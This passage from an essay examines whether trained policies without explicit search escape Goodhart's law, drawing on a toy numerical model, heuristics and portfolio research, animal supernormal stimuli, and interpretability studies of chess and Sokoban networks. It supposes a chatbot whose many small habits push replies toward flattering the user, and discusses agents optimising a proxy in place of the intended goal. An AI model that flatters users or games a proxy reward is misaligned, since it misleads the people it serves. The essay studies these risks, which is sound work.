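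This does not imply premise 2, which concerns the situations a policy brings about. A familiar action can have unfamiliar results when circumstances change. In the numerical model, the satisficer's expected goal value fell from 1.33 to −0.67 when the available options became more extreme, even though its rule stayed the same.

Another difficulty is that in reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, and extra computing power mostly goes into generating more of it. One reader pointed out that with enough exploration, the data will include the same bad solutions that a search would have found, and the amortised policy will learn to produce them. Avoiding this would require removing those solutions from the data, which might be as hard as keeping a search from finding them.

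Another critic objected that describing a system as a model of its data doesn't make it benign, because almost any system fits that description. Everything would depend on having the right data, and a developer who had examples of a superintelligent system behaving well would already have solved most of the problem. Another reader defended Millidge on this point, arguing that the textbook example shows the description does exclude something. But what it excludes is answers much better than those in the data, which limits the system's usefulness as well as its danger.

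### Turner's agents, which do plan

Turner's argument about values, also from 2022, allows the policy to use search. He uses "value" to mean a part of the policy that makes certain actions more likely in certain contexts. For example, a person who values candy has a rule that makes her reach for candy when she sees it, another that makes her plan to get some when she is hungry and short of sugar, and another that makes her salivate when she is hungry and hears the word. A real person would have thousands of these rules. If the salivation rule disappeared, she would still value candy in the ordinary sense.

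On this view, asking her to maximise her candy value makes no sense, because the value is a collection of influences with no numerical output to increase. Someone could search for whatever made the relevant neurons fire most strongly, but would probably find a bizarre stimulus and very little candy. Her values "steer optimization", in Turner's phrase, and nothing is optimising against them, so they can be crude and incomplete without the severe consequences that an incomplete score has for a maximiser.

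Turner illustrates the contrast with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, which he calls evaluation-child, the boy cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. He looks for the plan she would rate highest, so her judgement has to be right about every plan he can imagine, and a cleverer boy can imagine more plans. In the other, value-child, the boy cares about working hard and behaving well. He has no interest in tricking his mother's judgement, because a plan that only looked like hard work wouldn't give him what he wants.

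Value-child can still make mistakes through the optimiser's curse, a close relative of regressional Goodhart. The more options he compares, the more likely he is to pick one he has overestimated. Turner accepts this but thinks the effect is usually mild. A researcher choosing between three projects may overrate one without disaster. The effect is severe only when she searches through a vast number of plans, some of which would fool her completely, and an agent that understands its own thinking would avoid such a search. An AI that valued diamonds, for instance, could predict that exploring plans designed to deceive it would produce fewer diamonds than improving its method of making them.

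Turner sketched such an agent in code. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, and predicts the consequences of each. It accepts a change if it expects the change to lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. This is a search, so the agent does not satisfy premise 1.

The numerical model shows how much depends on when such a planner stops. Suppose it scores plans by the proxy u, starts at u = 0, and draws each suggestion at random from the same exponential distribution as before. Because the distribution is memoryless, every accepted improvement raises u by 1 on average. After k improvements, u has a mean of k and a variance of k, and the expected goal value is

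k − (k² + k)/6 = k(5 − k)/6.

This is 1 after two or three improvements, 0 after five, and −4 after eight. A planner that gives up after five failed suggestions in a row will usually stop fairly early. The chance that five suggestions include a better one is 23 per cent at u = 3 and 3 per cent at u = 5. A more persistent planner will keep going into the harmful region in small steps, each of which looks like an improvement.

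### Objections to Turner

One reader doubted that the two children were really different, because the agent in Turner's pseudocode proposes plans, scores them and keeps the better ones, which is just what Turner had warned against. Turner replied that an agent's history affects which plans it thinks of. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman, for example, come up with different ideas and also judge them differently. An agent trained to make diamonds would think of ways to make diamonds, whereas one trained to get high scores from a diamond evaluator would think of studying the evaluator. Turner admitted that he could not satisfactorily define the difference.

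The critic accepted that history matters, but said the question then became how the mother would train her son to be value-child. She might instead get an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. This boy doesn't deceive anyone, including himself. Turner suggested that they disagreed mainly about difficulty. He thought instilling good values would be easier than getting good results from an agent that pursues evaluations, and he took the critic to think both were hard.

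Almost-value-child is a clear case of extremal Goodhart. Difficulty correlates with learning in the courses he has taken, but he pursues difficulty to the point where the correlation fails. Turner's defence protects an agent from errors about its own values, but here the problem is that the agent's values differ from someone else's. Another reader made the same point about an AI that makes diamonds. If its concept of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's, it may find what it considers an excellent new way of making diamonds, and the programmer will consider it an exploit. There seems to be no conflict only because the description leaves out the programmer.

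Turner answered that people with different tastes don't normally exploit each other. If Turner likes latte and his child likes mocha, the child isn't searching for drinks that Turner would overrate. This is fair for small differences and modest ambitions. Turner conceded, though, that an AI that valued paperclips would systematically choose plans that were bad for people. He preferred not to call such cases Goodhart problems, since the agent optimises according to its values and nothing optimises the values themselves. But Manheim and Garrabrant's definition doesn't specify what must do the optimising. If training selected the boy's interests because they produced high marks, it optimised a proxy, whatever the boy was trying to do.

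The complaint about weak optimisation came up here too. Suppose value-child moves to a tropical island during a pandemic, to live with an indulgent grandmother and study from recorded lectures. Little there triggers the rules he learned in a classroom. One critic argued that a capable child would notice that he values hard work, make it an explicit goal, and plan for the new distractions. The critic argued that people are most effective when they do this, and that advanced AI systems would do it routinely. They would work out what their various rules were for and pursue that single purpose everywhere, which would bring Goodhart's law back. The critic compared this to a kind person who condenses her values into a strict utilitarianism and then does terrible things for the greater good.

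A reader sympathetic to Turner replied that the decision to adopt an explicit goal must come from existing rules, and that those rules would resist a goal that conflicted with them. Few children who start out valuing friendship and not killing people abandon these values when they take up philosophy. The critic answered that most people don't take their philosophy very seriously, and that a superintelligent system would. Neither side had much evidence about AI systems. Still, as the island example shows, rules that work only in a familiar setting are less useful outside it, so developers will want systems that can go beyond such rules.

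In an imagined exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI, Turner considered the related worry that becoming more intelligent looks a lot like considering more options, which would make the optimiser's curse severe again. He answered that an agent that cared about diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that made it delude itself. This answer assumes the agent can foresee which improvements would have that effect. He also agreed with a reader that small changes in the strength of an agent's values might suddenly make a catastrophic plan attractive, and called such shifts a key source of danger.

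### Familiar to whom?

The argument is valid only if "familiar" has the same meaning in premises 2 and 3. The word could refer either to the checked range, which the designer examined, or to the visited range, which the policy encountered in training. If it means the checked range, premise 3 is nearly true by definition, but premise 2 becomes much stronger than anything Millidge defends, since nothing about generalisation keeps a policy within the situations its designer happened to examine. If it means the visited range, premise 2 is more plausible, but premise 3 needs its own argument. Millidge's condition that the training data make unsafe outcomes improbable is close to an assumption that premise 3 is true.

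In the numerical model, suppose a developer runs a maximiser over ten options many times and trains an amortised policy to reproduce its choices exactly. The policy has an expected goal value of 1.24. Its lack of search protects this value even if a million options later become available, because the policy doesn't search them. But if the designer checked values only up to u = 3, about 40 per cent of the policy's choices already lie outside the checked range.

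Now suppose the developer produces the training examples with a maximiser that chooses from a thousand options. The new policy doesn't search either, and it stays within its visited range, where u averages 7.49. Its expected goal value is −2.13, the same as the maximiser's.

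## When simple rules succeed and fail in people and animals

Researchers have spent decades studying when the simple rules used by people and animals work. Their results bear on premise 2 of the optimistic argument, that a policy without search does not bring about situations in which the proxy lies far beyond familiar values. Rules that ignore most of the available information often predict better than methods that use all of it, and they avoid some of the wild choices that optimisers make. But many of these rules fail when the environment changes.

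### Why ignoring information can reduce error

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of heuristics with a standard result from statistics. Suppose someone fits a rule to a sample of data and then uses it to predict new cases. Averaged over all the samples she might have drawn, her squared error has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the rules a person would have fitted to different samples. Variance measures how much those rules scatter around their average, and noise is the part that no rule could predict. A thermometer that always reads one degree too high has a bias of 1 and no variance, so its squared error is 1. A thermometer that is right on average but typically misses by two degrees has no bias but a variance of 4, so it is worse than the biased one.

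Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew samples of 30 observations and fitted polynomial curves, which can bend more often the higher their degree. Higher degrees always fitted the sample better, but predictions for new observations were best at degree 4 and got worse beyond it. In a second, artificial case, the true curve had degree 3. A curve of degree 2 can't match that shape, but it predicted better than a curve of degree 10, which could match it but also bent to follow the noise in each sample.

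Take-the-best, which decides between two things on the first cue that separates them, simplifies more drastically than a low-degree curve. Gigerenzer, Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein tested it in 20 studies against multiple regression, the usual way to weigh many cues together. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from part of the data and then predicted the rest. Regression looked up 7.7 cues on average, and take-the-best looked up 2.4. Regression fitted the data it had learned from better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases, averaged across the studies. Tallying, which counts the cues on each side and weights them equally, was also more accurate than regression on new cases. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to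 do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

More powerful methods didn't clearly do better than take-the-best. Nick Chater and colleagues tried the German city task with a small neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that compare each new case with remembered ones. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind with larger samples. Brighton later noticed that the test had included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that fit those cities too closely. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) also report that it nearly always beats the more sophisticated methods when the learning sample is small.

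The likely reason is that the other methods try to estimate how the cues depend on one another, and a small sample gives poor estimates. To check this, Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments and compared take-the-best with a more careful version that ranks each cue by how well it does after the earlier cues have failed to decide. Take-the-best did better where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible and the cues differed only in how often they separated two options. The careful version did better where the cues were uncorrelated, even though take-the-best had no bias there. In both environments, variance accounted for nearly all the difference between the two versions.

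Take-the-best therefore succeeds because the rule suits the environment and the amount of data, which limits what we can infer from it about trained networks. The neural network in these contests was one of the complicated methods that lost, so a policy that acts without searching doesn't necessarily share the strengths of take-the-best. A large network also learns from far more than a few dozen cities, and variance is usually a smaller problem when data are plentiful.

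### Equal division against optimised portfolios

Portfolio choice is a closer comparison because one of the strategies really is a maximiser. An investor has to divide her wealth among N assets. In the model that Harry Markowitz published in 1952, she chooses the fractions of her wealth that give the best trade-off between expected return and variance. If μ is the list of expected returns and Σ the table of variances and covariances, the best fractions are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. She doesn't know μ or Σ, so she estimates them from past returns and treats the estimates as the true values. Alternatively, she can put 1/N of her wealth into each asset, which requires no estimates.

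DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, show how badly the first method can go wrong with an example of two nearly identical assets. Both have a true expected return of 8 per cent a year and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best division is half and half. Now suppose the investor overestimates the first asset's return by a single point, at 9 per cent. When two assets have the same variance, the optimal share of each is proportional to its own return minus the correlation times the other's return:

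first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08

second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

These add up to 0.17, so the first share is 1.08/0.17, or 635 per cent of her wealth, and the second is −535 per cent. The negative share means she borrows the second asset and sells it to buy more of the first. By her estimates, the portfolio should return 14.4 per cent. Both assets actually return 8 per cent, so the portfolio does too, but its volatility is 26 per cent instead of 20. Equal division can't produce this error because it doesn't use the estimates.

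The economist Richard Michaud called this kind of optimiser an "error-maximiser". According to *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026), errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances, and expected returns are notoriously hard to estimate.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested how much this matters with real data by comparing 14 models with equal division on seven sets of monthly returns. Many of the models included some correction for estimation error. In the main test, each model used estimates from the previous 120 months to choose a portfolio, and the researchers recorded its return the following month. They then moved forward a month and repeated this until the data ran out.

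None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return that the investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. Turnover is the amount of trading a strategy requires.

The monthly Sharpe ratios of the plain Markowitz optimiser, from the 2006 version, show how much of its advantage depended on hindsight.

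| Dataset | Optimiser with hindsight | Optimiser using past data only | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US share portfolios with four market factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

The optimiser's shares in a set of industry portfolios ranged from −322 to 145 per cent with hindsight, but without it they ranged from about −3.8 million to 970,000 per cent, which no broker would allow.

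DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the optimiser would need. In the simplest case, where the investor knows the covariances and estimates only the expected returns, equal division has the smaller expected loss if

A² − B² < N/M.

Here A is the true Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, B is that of equal division, and M is the number of months of data. The left side represents the gain from perfect optimisation, and the right side represents the loss from estimation error. For example, if A is 0.15 and B is 0.12, the left side is 0.0081, and with 25 assets the optimiser needs more than 25/0.0081 months of data, or about 3,100. Using figures calibrated to the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues estimate that it needs more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50, while investors typically use 60 or 120.

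### Criticism of the equal-division result

Later researchers agreed that the plain optimiser does badly in these tests but questioned the test conditions. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the short rolling samples, which often produce implausible forecasts. For example, a sample might predict that cash will outperform shares because it did so over the past five years. The three researchers built more than 50,000 portfolios from 13 datasets, using longer samples or simple but plausible assumptions about returns, and the optimised portfolios usually beat equal division. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, attribute the original result largely to a research design that favoured portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. They found that optimisation often beats equal division, though trading costs can cancel out the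 gains.

A calculation in *Bounds on Portfolio Quality* (2014) suggests that the original result is unsurprising. From 1927 to 2013, equal division among ten US industry portfolios and the overall market had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.65, and the best portfolio in hindsight had about 0.99. Even if 0.99 was the true maximum, the paper's bound implies that a method that learns from five years of data has an expected ratio of at most 0.57, which is lower than that of equal division.

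*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again no strategy beat equal division on every dataset and measure, but more strategies than in the original beat it on some of them. The plain optimiser's results were erratic. After trading costs, its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.42 against 0.19 for equal division in one dataset, and 0.06 against 0.22 in another. *Measuring the risk or reducing it, that is the question* (2026) cites recent work on both sides of the debate.

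An investor can also get much of the protection without giving up optimisation. DeMiguel and colleagues tried minimising variance without using expected returns or allowing negative positions. This gave a higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in four of the six datasets for which they report results, but only one of those differences was statistically significant. As *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) explains, forbidding negative positions has the same effect as shrinking some of the estimated covariances. The limit works even when the truly best portfolio would include some negative positions.

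### How estimation error differs from extremal Goodhart

In terms of Goodhart's law, a portfolio's estimated performance is the proxy U and its true performance is the goal V. The optimiser picks the portfolio with the highest U, and U probably overestimates V for that portfolio. This is mainly regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. It is more harmful than the textbook case because the investor in the two-asset example took on more risk for no extra return.

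Estimation error shrinks as data accumulate, so the optimiser should win after enough months, provided the market doesn't change in the meantime. Extremal Goodhart is different because more data from within the checked range don't help. A basketball scout who measured another million players of ordinary height would learn nothing about the effects of a pituitary disorder.

The two problems overlap in practice, because an optimiser with poor estimates often ends up at extreme positions. An investor who can't put 635 per cent of her wealth into one asset avoids that mistake whatever its cause. Unlike most heuristics, equal division doesn't respond to the proxy at all, so a misleading proxy can't affect it. However, *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* notes that equal division can beat the estimated optimum while lying far from the true one. Take-the-best and satisficing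 do respond to cues, and can choose badly when a cue is misleading.

### Extremes that the rule did not seek

Gull chicks get food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, which stimulates the parent to regurgitate. This works well in an ordinary nest because the red spots a chick sees there usually belong to its parents. But chicks are easy to fool. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* describes an experiment in which researchers played recorded gull calls to one-day-old yellow-legged gulls and then nodded a dummy head in front of them, a standard way to make chicks beg.

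The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made experiments of this kind famous in the mid-twentieth century. He found that herring gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it produces a stronger response than the natural object the response evolved for.

In 2009, Carel ten Cate and colleagues pointed out that Tinbergen had adjusted some of the figures in his related work on the colour of the spot. He did this because the chicks had seen the red-spotted model more often than the others and had probably grown used to it. His later accounts didn't mention the adjustment. When ten Cate's group repeated the experiment with a better design, the chicks did prefer red, so the adjustment seems to have been reasonable.

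People can also create a supernormal stimulus by accident. In the early 1980s, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Females of the species are large, brown and shiny, with small dimples on their wing cases. The bottles were brown and shiny too, but larger, and had rows of small bumps in the glass. Before people started leaving bottles by the road, a male that approached anything with these features would usually have found a female.

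An "evolutionary trap" is ecologists' term for what happens when an animal relies on a cue that used to lead to good results, and a rapid change in its environment, often caused by people, breaks the connection. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this is normally the sea, but in a coastal town it may be a street lamp. Mayflies find water by the polarised light reflected from its surface. Dry asphalt can polarise light more strongly than a pond does, so mayflies sometimes lay their eggs on a road, where the eggs die. This trap is especially bad because mayflies may prefer the road to a pond beside it.

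Unusually strong signals don't always produce a stronger response. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and earlier studies had suggested that cuckoo nestlings get more food from their hosts through exaggerated begging. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes a test on barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The researchers played the swallows calls from cuckoo nestlings raised by swallows and from others raised by Oriental reed warblers, a common host. Neither made the parents bring food more often. Males brought it less often, and females did so when they heard the calls of the warbler-raised nestlings. A rule can therefore produce a weaker response to a signal that is too strong or too strange, though the experiment doesn't show which of these reduced the feeding.

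By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the beetles' mistake isn't extremal Goodhart, because nobody designed the bottles to attract beetles. The cuckoo's calls are closer to adversarial Goodhart, since natural selection may have shaped them to exploit the host's response. Neither the beetle nor the host bird has searched through many options for the strongest signal, but this doesn't protect them if the strongest signal is already in front of them.

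### The dispute over sugar

The human taste for sugar, Garrabrant's example of extremal Goodhart, is harder to classify. One reader objected that sugar was an accurate guide to calories, which our ancestors lacked, and that a packet of modern cakes would have benefited them. On this account, people have an open-ended preference for something whose benefits eventually turn into harms, and nobody has hacked the signal. The reader suggested the bright colours of fruit as a better example, since they once indicated vitamins and growers now breed for them directly.

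Garrabrant replied that the ancestors and the cakes were exactly what he meant. People in effect learned that sugar was good at a time when it was scarce, and the lesson failed once they became good at getting more. The reader still didn't think that extrapolating beyond one's data should count as Goodhart's law, and wanted to reserve the term for cases where the proxy stops tracking the goal even though one of them stays in its usual range. An artificial sweetener, for instance, tastes as sweet as sugar but provides hardly any calories. Garrabrant agreed that not every mismatch between past and present conditions is a Goodhart effect, but he counted those caused by optimising for the proxy.

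Much of this is a disagreement about what a word covers, but the two examples challenge different parts of the optimistic argument. The numerical model fits Garrabrant's account of sugar, since V rises with u at first and falls once u is large. The sweetener is a problem for premise 3, the claim that proxy and goal go together at familiar values, because its sweetness is ordinary, so a rule that avoided every extreme would still be wrong about it.

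Sugar also passes Garrabrant's test, even though the person who eats it does little searching. She may just take whatever tastes good from the nearest shelf, because generations of farmers, refiners and manufacturers have already done the optimising. So it is unclear whether her taste for sweetness "brings about" the extreme, in the words of premise 2. Her own choice does little to change what is on sale, but shops stock sweet food because millions of people like it.

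### The numerical model when the options change

The options in the model normally have proxy values u that average 1, and V = u − u²/6. The equivalent of a street full of cake shops is a higher mean. Suppose the mean becomes m while everything else stays the same. A satisficer that takes the first option above 2 then gets an average u of 2 + m, with a variance of m², so its expected goal value is

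(2 + m) − ((2 + m)² + m²)/6.

For m = 4, this is 6 − (36 + 16)/6 = −2.67. The maximiser's options are now four times as large, so the highest of ten averages 11.7 instead of 2.93, and the maximiser's expected goal value falls to −15.3.

The table gives the results for several means. The last column adds a satisficer with an upper limit, which takes the first option between 2 and 3. Both satisficers can search for as long as they need.

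| Mean u of the options | Takes the first option | Highest of 10 | First above 2 | First between 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.89 | 0.67 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −6.41 | −0.67 | 1.44 |
| 4 | −1.33 | −15.3 | −2.67 | 1.44 |

The ordinary satisficer fails far less badly than the maximiser. When the mean is 4, it ends up with a negative goal value 37 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for the maximiser. This partly supports the idea that stopping early limits the damage. However, once the mean rises above 2, the satisficer does worse than someone who takes whatever comes first. Its threshold, which was useful when most options were too small, now makes it reject the small options that have become the safest.

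The change barely affects the satisficer with an upper limit, because it never takes an option outside the range from 2 to 3, where V is always between 1.33 and 1.5. A designer who has checked the proxy only up to u = 3 can set this limit without knowing what happens beyond it. However, the limit makes the search longer. When the mean is 1, about one option in twelve qualifies, so with only ten to look at, the satisficer would find nothing acceptable 41 per cent of the time. The limit also protects only against large values of u. It would not exclude an option like the sweetener, which has an ordinary proxy value and a poor goal value.

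The evidence from animals is mostly consistent with premise 2 as worded, since the beetles and mayflies did not create the bottles and roads they responded to. But the optimistic argument needs a stronger premise, that a policy without search won't encounter extreme proxy values from any source, or won't act on them if it does. Whether it encounters them depends on its environment, and whether it acts on them depends on whether its response levels off or keeps growing as the cue gets stronger. A policy without search can respond in either way. For example, a gull chick doesn't search for the reddest object on the beach, but it still pecks more at the rod than at the model of its parent's head.

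## Whether many heuristics together amount to an optimiser

Premise 1 of the optimistic argument combines the claim that a trained policy consists of rules triggered by particular contexts with the claim that the policy does not search for the option with the highest proxy value. Critics reply that the first claim gives little support to the second. If a single score has shaped a very large set of rules, the rules together may choose what a maximiser would choose, even though no individual rule compares options. Take-the-best uses only a few cues, whereas a large neural network can contain a huge number of rules, and training adjusts them all to the same reward.

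### Stored answers and small pushes

Suppose someone runs a maximiser on every situation a policy could meet and records its choices in a table. A policy that only looks up its answers in the table never searches, but it makes the same choices as the maximiser in all of those situations.

Such tables quickly become too big. Ten yes-or-no cues allow 1,024 situations, and fifty allow more than a quadrillion. A policy for a complicated environment therefore needs rules that each cover many situations, and most of these rules will be crude. They can still produce extreme results if their effects add up.

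In the numerical model, u measures how warmly a chatbot's reply agrees with the user, and V = u − u²/6. The chatbot in this model has picked up many small habits, such as opening with a compliment, repeating the user's phrases or leaving out an objection. Each habit adds 0.06 to u on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the habits vary independently. A single habit is hard to tell from noise, since it lowers u 42 per cent of the time. But the average combined effect of n habits grows in proportion to n, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n.

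| Number of habits | Average u | Standard deviation | Chance that u is above zero | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 58% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 74% | 0.39 |
| 37 | 2.22 | 1.82 | 89% | 0.84 |
| 100 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 98% | −1.50 |

The last column is 0.045n − 0.0006n², assuming the formula for V also holds when u is negative, so that cold replies do harm too. The expected goal value rises until the chatbot has about 37 habits, then falls, and is negative beyond 75. With a hundred habits, the chatbot averages a u of 6 without comparing any replies. A maximiser would have to take the warmest of about 226 replies to reach the same average.

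The argument requires the habits to push replies in the same direction on the whole. If they cooled replies as often as they warmed them, u would average zero however many habits there were. Reinforcement learning can align them, since it strengthens whatever tends to raise the score. It matters less whether the habits are independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1, u would have a standard deviation of 9.9 instead of 3 with a hundred habits, but it would still average 6.

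A more doubtful assumption is that each habit adds its 0.06 however warm the reply already is. A habit of softening harsh replies, for example, has no effect once the reply is friendly. If all hundred habits stopped working at u = 3, they would hold u near the point where V is highest. But there is no obvious reason for training to produce habits that stop there, because a habit that kept raising u would earn more reward.

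### How language models add up rules to do arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied how four language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =". They asked whether the models had learned a general method, like the column subtraction taught in school, or had memorised the answers.

The researchers looked for the parts of a model that mattered by running it on one question, replacing a single component's activity with its activity on a different question, and measuring how far the probabilities of the two answers shifted. In Llama3-8B, the components they found accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on arithmetic. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough.

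Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as whether the first number is even. No single rule can solve the problem, but a few together can quickly narrow down the answer. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 140 to 160, and a third favours answers that end in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, is favoured by all three.

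Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to a rule of this kind, then switched off one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent on questions the rule applied to, and by less on other questions. The drop was only partial because each answer depends on several types of rule. In another experiment, they switched off the neurons for all the rules relevant to a particular question. Switching off 25 such neurons per layer in Pythia-6.9B, the model whose training they traced, brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they examined.

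The questions that Llama3-8B got wrong had, on average, more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. So the total push seems to matter more than the number of rules behind it, as the additive argument assumes.

The study is limited because the researchers defined the types of rule by hand and chose models that represent a number like 226 as a single unit, which excludes methods that work digit by digit. Its bearing on Goodhart's law is also indirect. These models learned arithmetic by predicting text, and their rules push towards one right answer that can't be improved on, whereas a chatbot's reply can always be made more flattering.

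### Chess without a search tree

Chess is a harder test, because the value of a move may depend on what happens much later, and engines normally work this out by searching. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to reproduce the results of such searches. They used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from ten million Lichess games. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these 15 billion estimates, and then played without a search tree.

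In fast games against people, the chess model trained by Ruoss and colleagues reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as the program AlphaZero solved with search (95.6 per cent), though Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have been looking up stored answers. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that its occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs than against people.

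But this policy does search a little. In each position, it predicts the chance of winning after every legal move, about 30 on average, and plays the move with the highest prediction. It therefore maximises over a short list, relying on learned judgement instead of deeper calculation. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to name a move directly. These solved 66 per cent of puzzles, compared with 83 per cent for small networks that scored every move. Much of the gap is explained by the fact that the networks that named a move directly had learned from far fewer examples.

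The network in the open-source program Leela Chess Zero is closer to a policy without search, since it assigns probabilities to all the moves in a single pass. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the network alone was rated 2292, while the full program, which simulated 400 continuations before each move, was rated 2858. Although the network had learned a great deal from earlier searches, it played much worse without a new one.

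The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained can also fail to win from winning positions. It sorts chances of winning into 128 bands, and when several moves lead to near-certain victory, they all fall into the top band. The network then picks among them more or less at random, and may switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses. The researchers had to use Stockfish to help it finish such games. Once a score reaches its ceiling, a maximiser gains nothing by choosing a more extreme option. This makes the network play worse in chess, but in the numerical model a ceiling at u = 3 would prevent most of the harm.

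*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) reports that one of the team's networks finds a famous long king walk by the English grandmaster Nigel Short. The network could have planned the walk, as it appears to have done, but a good sense of where the king belongs might produce the same moves one at a time. Behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, so other researchers have looked inside the networks.

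### Plans inside the network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's network on 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version does not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that changed the network's preferred move. The network keeps separate information for each of the 64 squares, so they could copy its activity from the altered board into its processing of the original one square at a time.

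Replacing the activity on most squares made little difference. The exceptions included the square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity there, in one of the later layers, had a typical effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50 to 13 per cent. A simple classifier trained to read this future move from the network's activity was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a randomly initialised network.

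This is good evidence of looking ahead, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work in that direction. In puzzles with an alternative line of play, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. The network's use of look-ahead varied greatly between types of position.

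The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied an agent that learned the game through reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of what its moves would do.

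Researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity, which way the agent would next push a box off each square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. As the network kept processing, it extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced those that turned out to be blocked. The agent's plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

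To check that the routes guided the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short path and a long one. The agent normally took the short path. They then altered the network's activity to mark the short path as unused and point the agent towards the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved the puzzle by the long path 99 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for random alterations of similar size. In puzzles where a box had two possible routes, the figures were 81 and 4 per cent.

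Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design does this. Certain parts of its memory each stand for a direction. High activity for "right" at a square means the network will push a box there to the right. The connections between these parts work as local rules. For example, if a box will move right from one square, the network raises the activity for "right" at the next square too. A weaker rule allows for turns. Walls and other obstacles add negative activity that spreads back along a route and erases its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

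Erasing what these parts of the memory had stored cut the rate at which the network solved puzzles by 58 per cent. Erasing what the rest of the memory had stored cut it by about 10 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of structure in four more networks that they trained separately.

These findings are a serious problem for premise 1. "If a box moves right here, it will probably move right from the next square" is a simple rule triggered by a particular context, so the first half of the premise fits this network well. But together, many such rules generate routes, discard bad ones and select one. That is search, or very close to it, so the second half of the premise is false for this network.

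Turner could reply that the agent's plans are about boxes and targets, and don't make it a reward optimiser. That seems right, but the agent was rewarded for getting boxes onto targets, and an agent can search for ways to raise a proxy without having any concept of reward.

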